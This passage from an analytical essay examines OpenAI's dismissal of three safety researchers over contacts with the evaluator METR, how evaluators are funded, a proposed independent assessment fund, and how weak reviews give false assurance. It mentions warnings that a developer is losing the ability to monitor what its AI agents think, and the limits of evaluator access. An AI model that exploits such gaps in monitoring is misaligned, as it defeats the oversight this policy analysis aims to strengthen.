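Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was losing his job over how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had said or when. He added that talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as believing that the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied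 leaking any and invited OpenAI to put its concerns in writing.

OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it dismissed broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports that the company also referred to misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but did not say publicly what it was. An employer can have good reasons to keep such details private, including to protect the people it dismissed, but without the details no outsider can tell which account is right.

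Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the effect on other employees matters for verification. They know that three colleagues who dealt with outside evaluators have gone, but not which conversation went too far, so the cautious response is to say less. The three wrote to the company's safety leadership that their former colleagues were now afraid, and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

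The approved list in the November agreements is easier to justify than its critics allow, because an employee on the list knows that the company permits the conversation with evaluators. The list would protect employees more if OpenAI also promised in writing not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator honestly, and let evaluators interview staff in private. In October, a day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR had asked developers to allow private staff interviews.

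Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to cut its ties with METR, but METR was still one of the four organisations in November. METR's scope was smaller than it wanted, but no public evidence connects that to the dismissals.

### Who pays

Several evaluators avoid taking money from the companies they assess. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and it received an earlier grant through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from philanthropists. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

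Goodfire's position is less clear. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in its favour, but a company that its client might buy has more to lose from a harsh report than a charity does. Goodfire will probably help OpenAI find faults, but any public assurance it offers deserves less weight.

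*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes cutting the financial link between developers and their assessors. Leading developers would pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that was roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large listed companies pay for their financial audits. Assessors who worked with one developer would have to rotate after a set period.

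Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions in consulting fees, and Andersen looked away from signs of fraud. An AI evaluator that sells a developer other services would face the same temptation to overlook problems. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is working on an evaluation partnership with Anthropic. Accenture sells consulting to many large companies, so the terms of its payment will matter.

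Like the central payment in Gujarat, the fund prevents a developer from replacing a strict assessor with a lenient one. But the developers would supply most of the money, so they could threaten to leave together unless the law compelled them to stay. Rotation also loses experience, which helped METR finish its March review of Anthropic quickly. A fund could reduce this loss by keeping one experienced reviewer on each new team.

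For METR at least, money may no longer be the main constraint. A fund could not buy it the right to read OpenAI's internal messages. The fund's assessors could get that right only through a law or a condition that all the contributors accepted in advance. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that assessors need sufficient access, and also want a protected channel for reporting interference and penalties for companies that retaliate.

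### The harm a weak review can do

A weak review can leave people worse informed than no review if they mistake it for a strong one. Take again a safety case with a 20 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and suppose that a reviewer finds nothing. A reader who thinks the reviewer would catch 90 percent of such flaws will put the remaining chance at 2.4 percent. If the reviewer would really catch only 10 percent, the chance is still 18 percent, more than seven times the reader's estimate.

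In the security audits of large organisations that Krell has seen, auditors report real findings from the areas they reached, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Gyges goes further, writing that offering METR as a meaningful check on Anthropic is suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight. That accusation goes beyond the evidence. A company trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to give up its veto, and METR's published criticism has made Anthropic's reports more accurate. NPR also credits a recent METR report with raising concern about how much Anthropic already uses AI to speed up the development of its models.

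Evaluators can help correct the misunderstanding themselves. METR has objected to its early work on GPT-4 and Claude being described as audits, because that work consisted of informal pilots. Transluce will document the conditions of its assessment according to AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Such a statement is most useful when it names the flaws that the evaluator would have missed. For example, "We could not study internal-only models" is much more informative than "our access was limited".

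False assurance would do the most harm if companies began to rely on one another's evaluators. Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down AI development. Suppose two rivals agree to limit the size of their training runs, and evaluators inside each company confirm that it is complying. If the evaluators in one company can see only the runs it shows them, they would report compliance even if it were breaking the agreement, and the other company may hold back for months because of that report. To check compliance, access to records of all computing use would matter more than permission to test any particular model.
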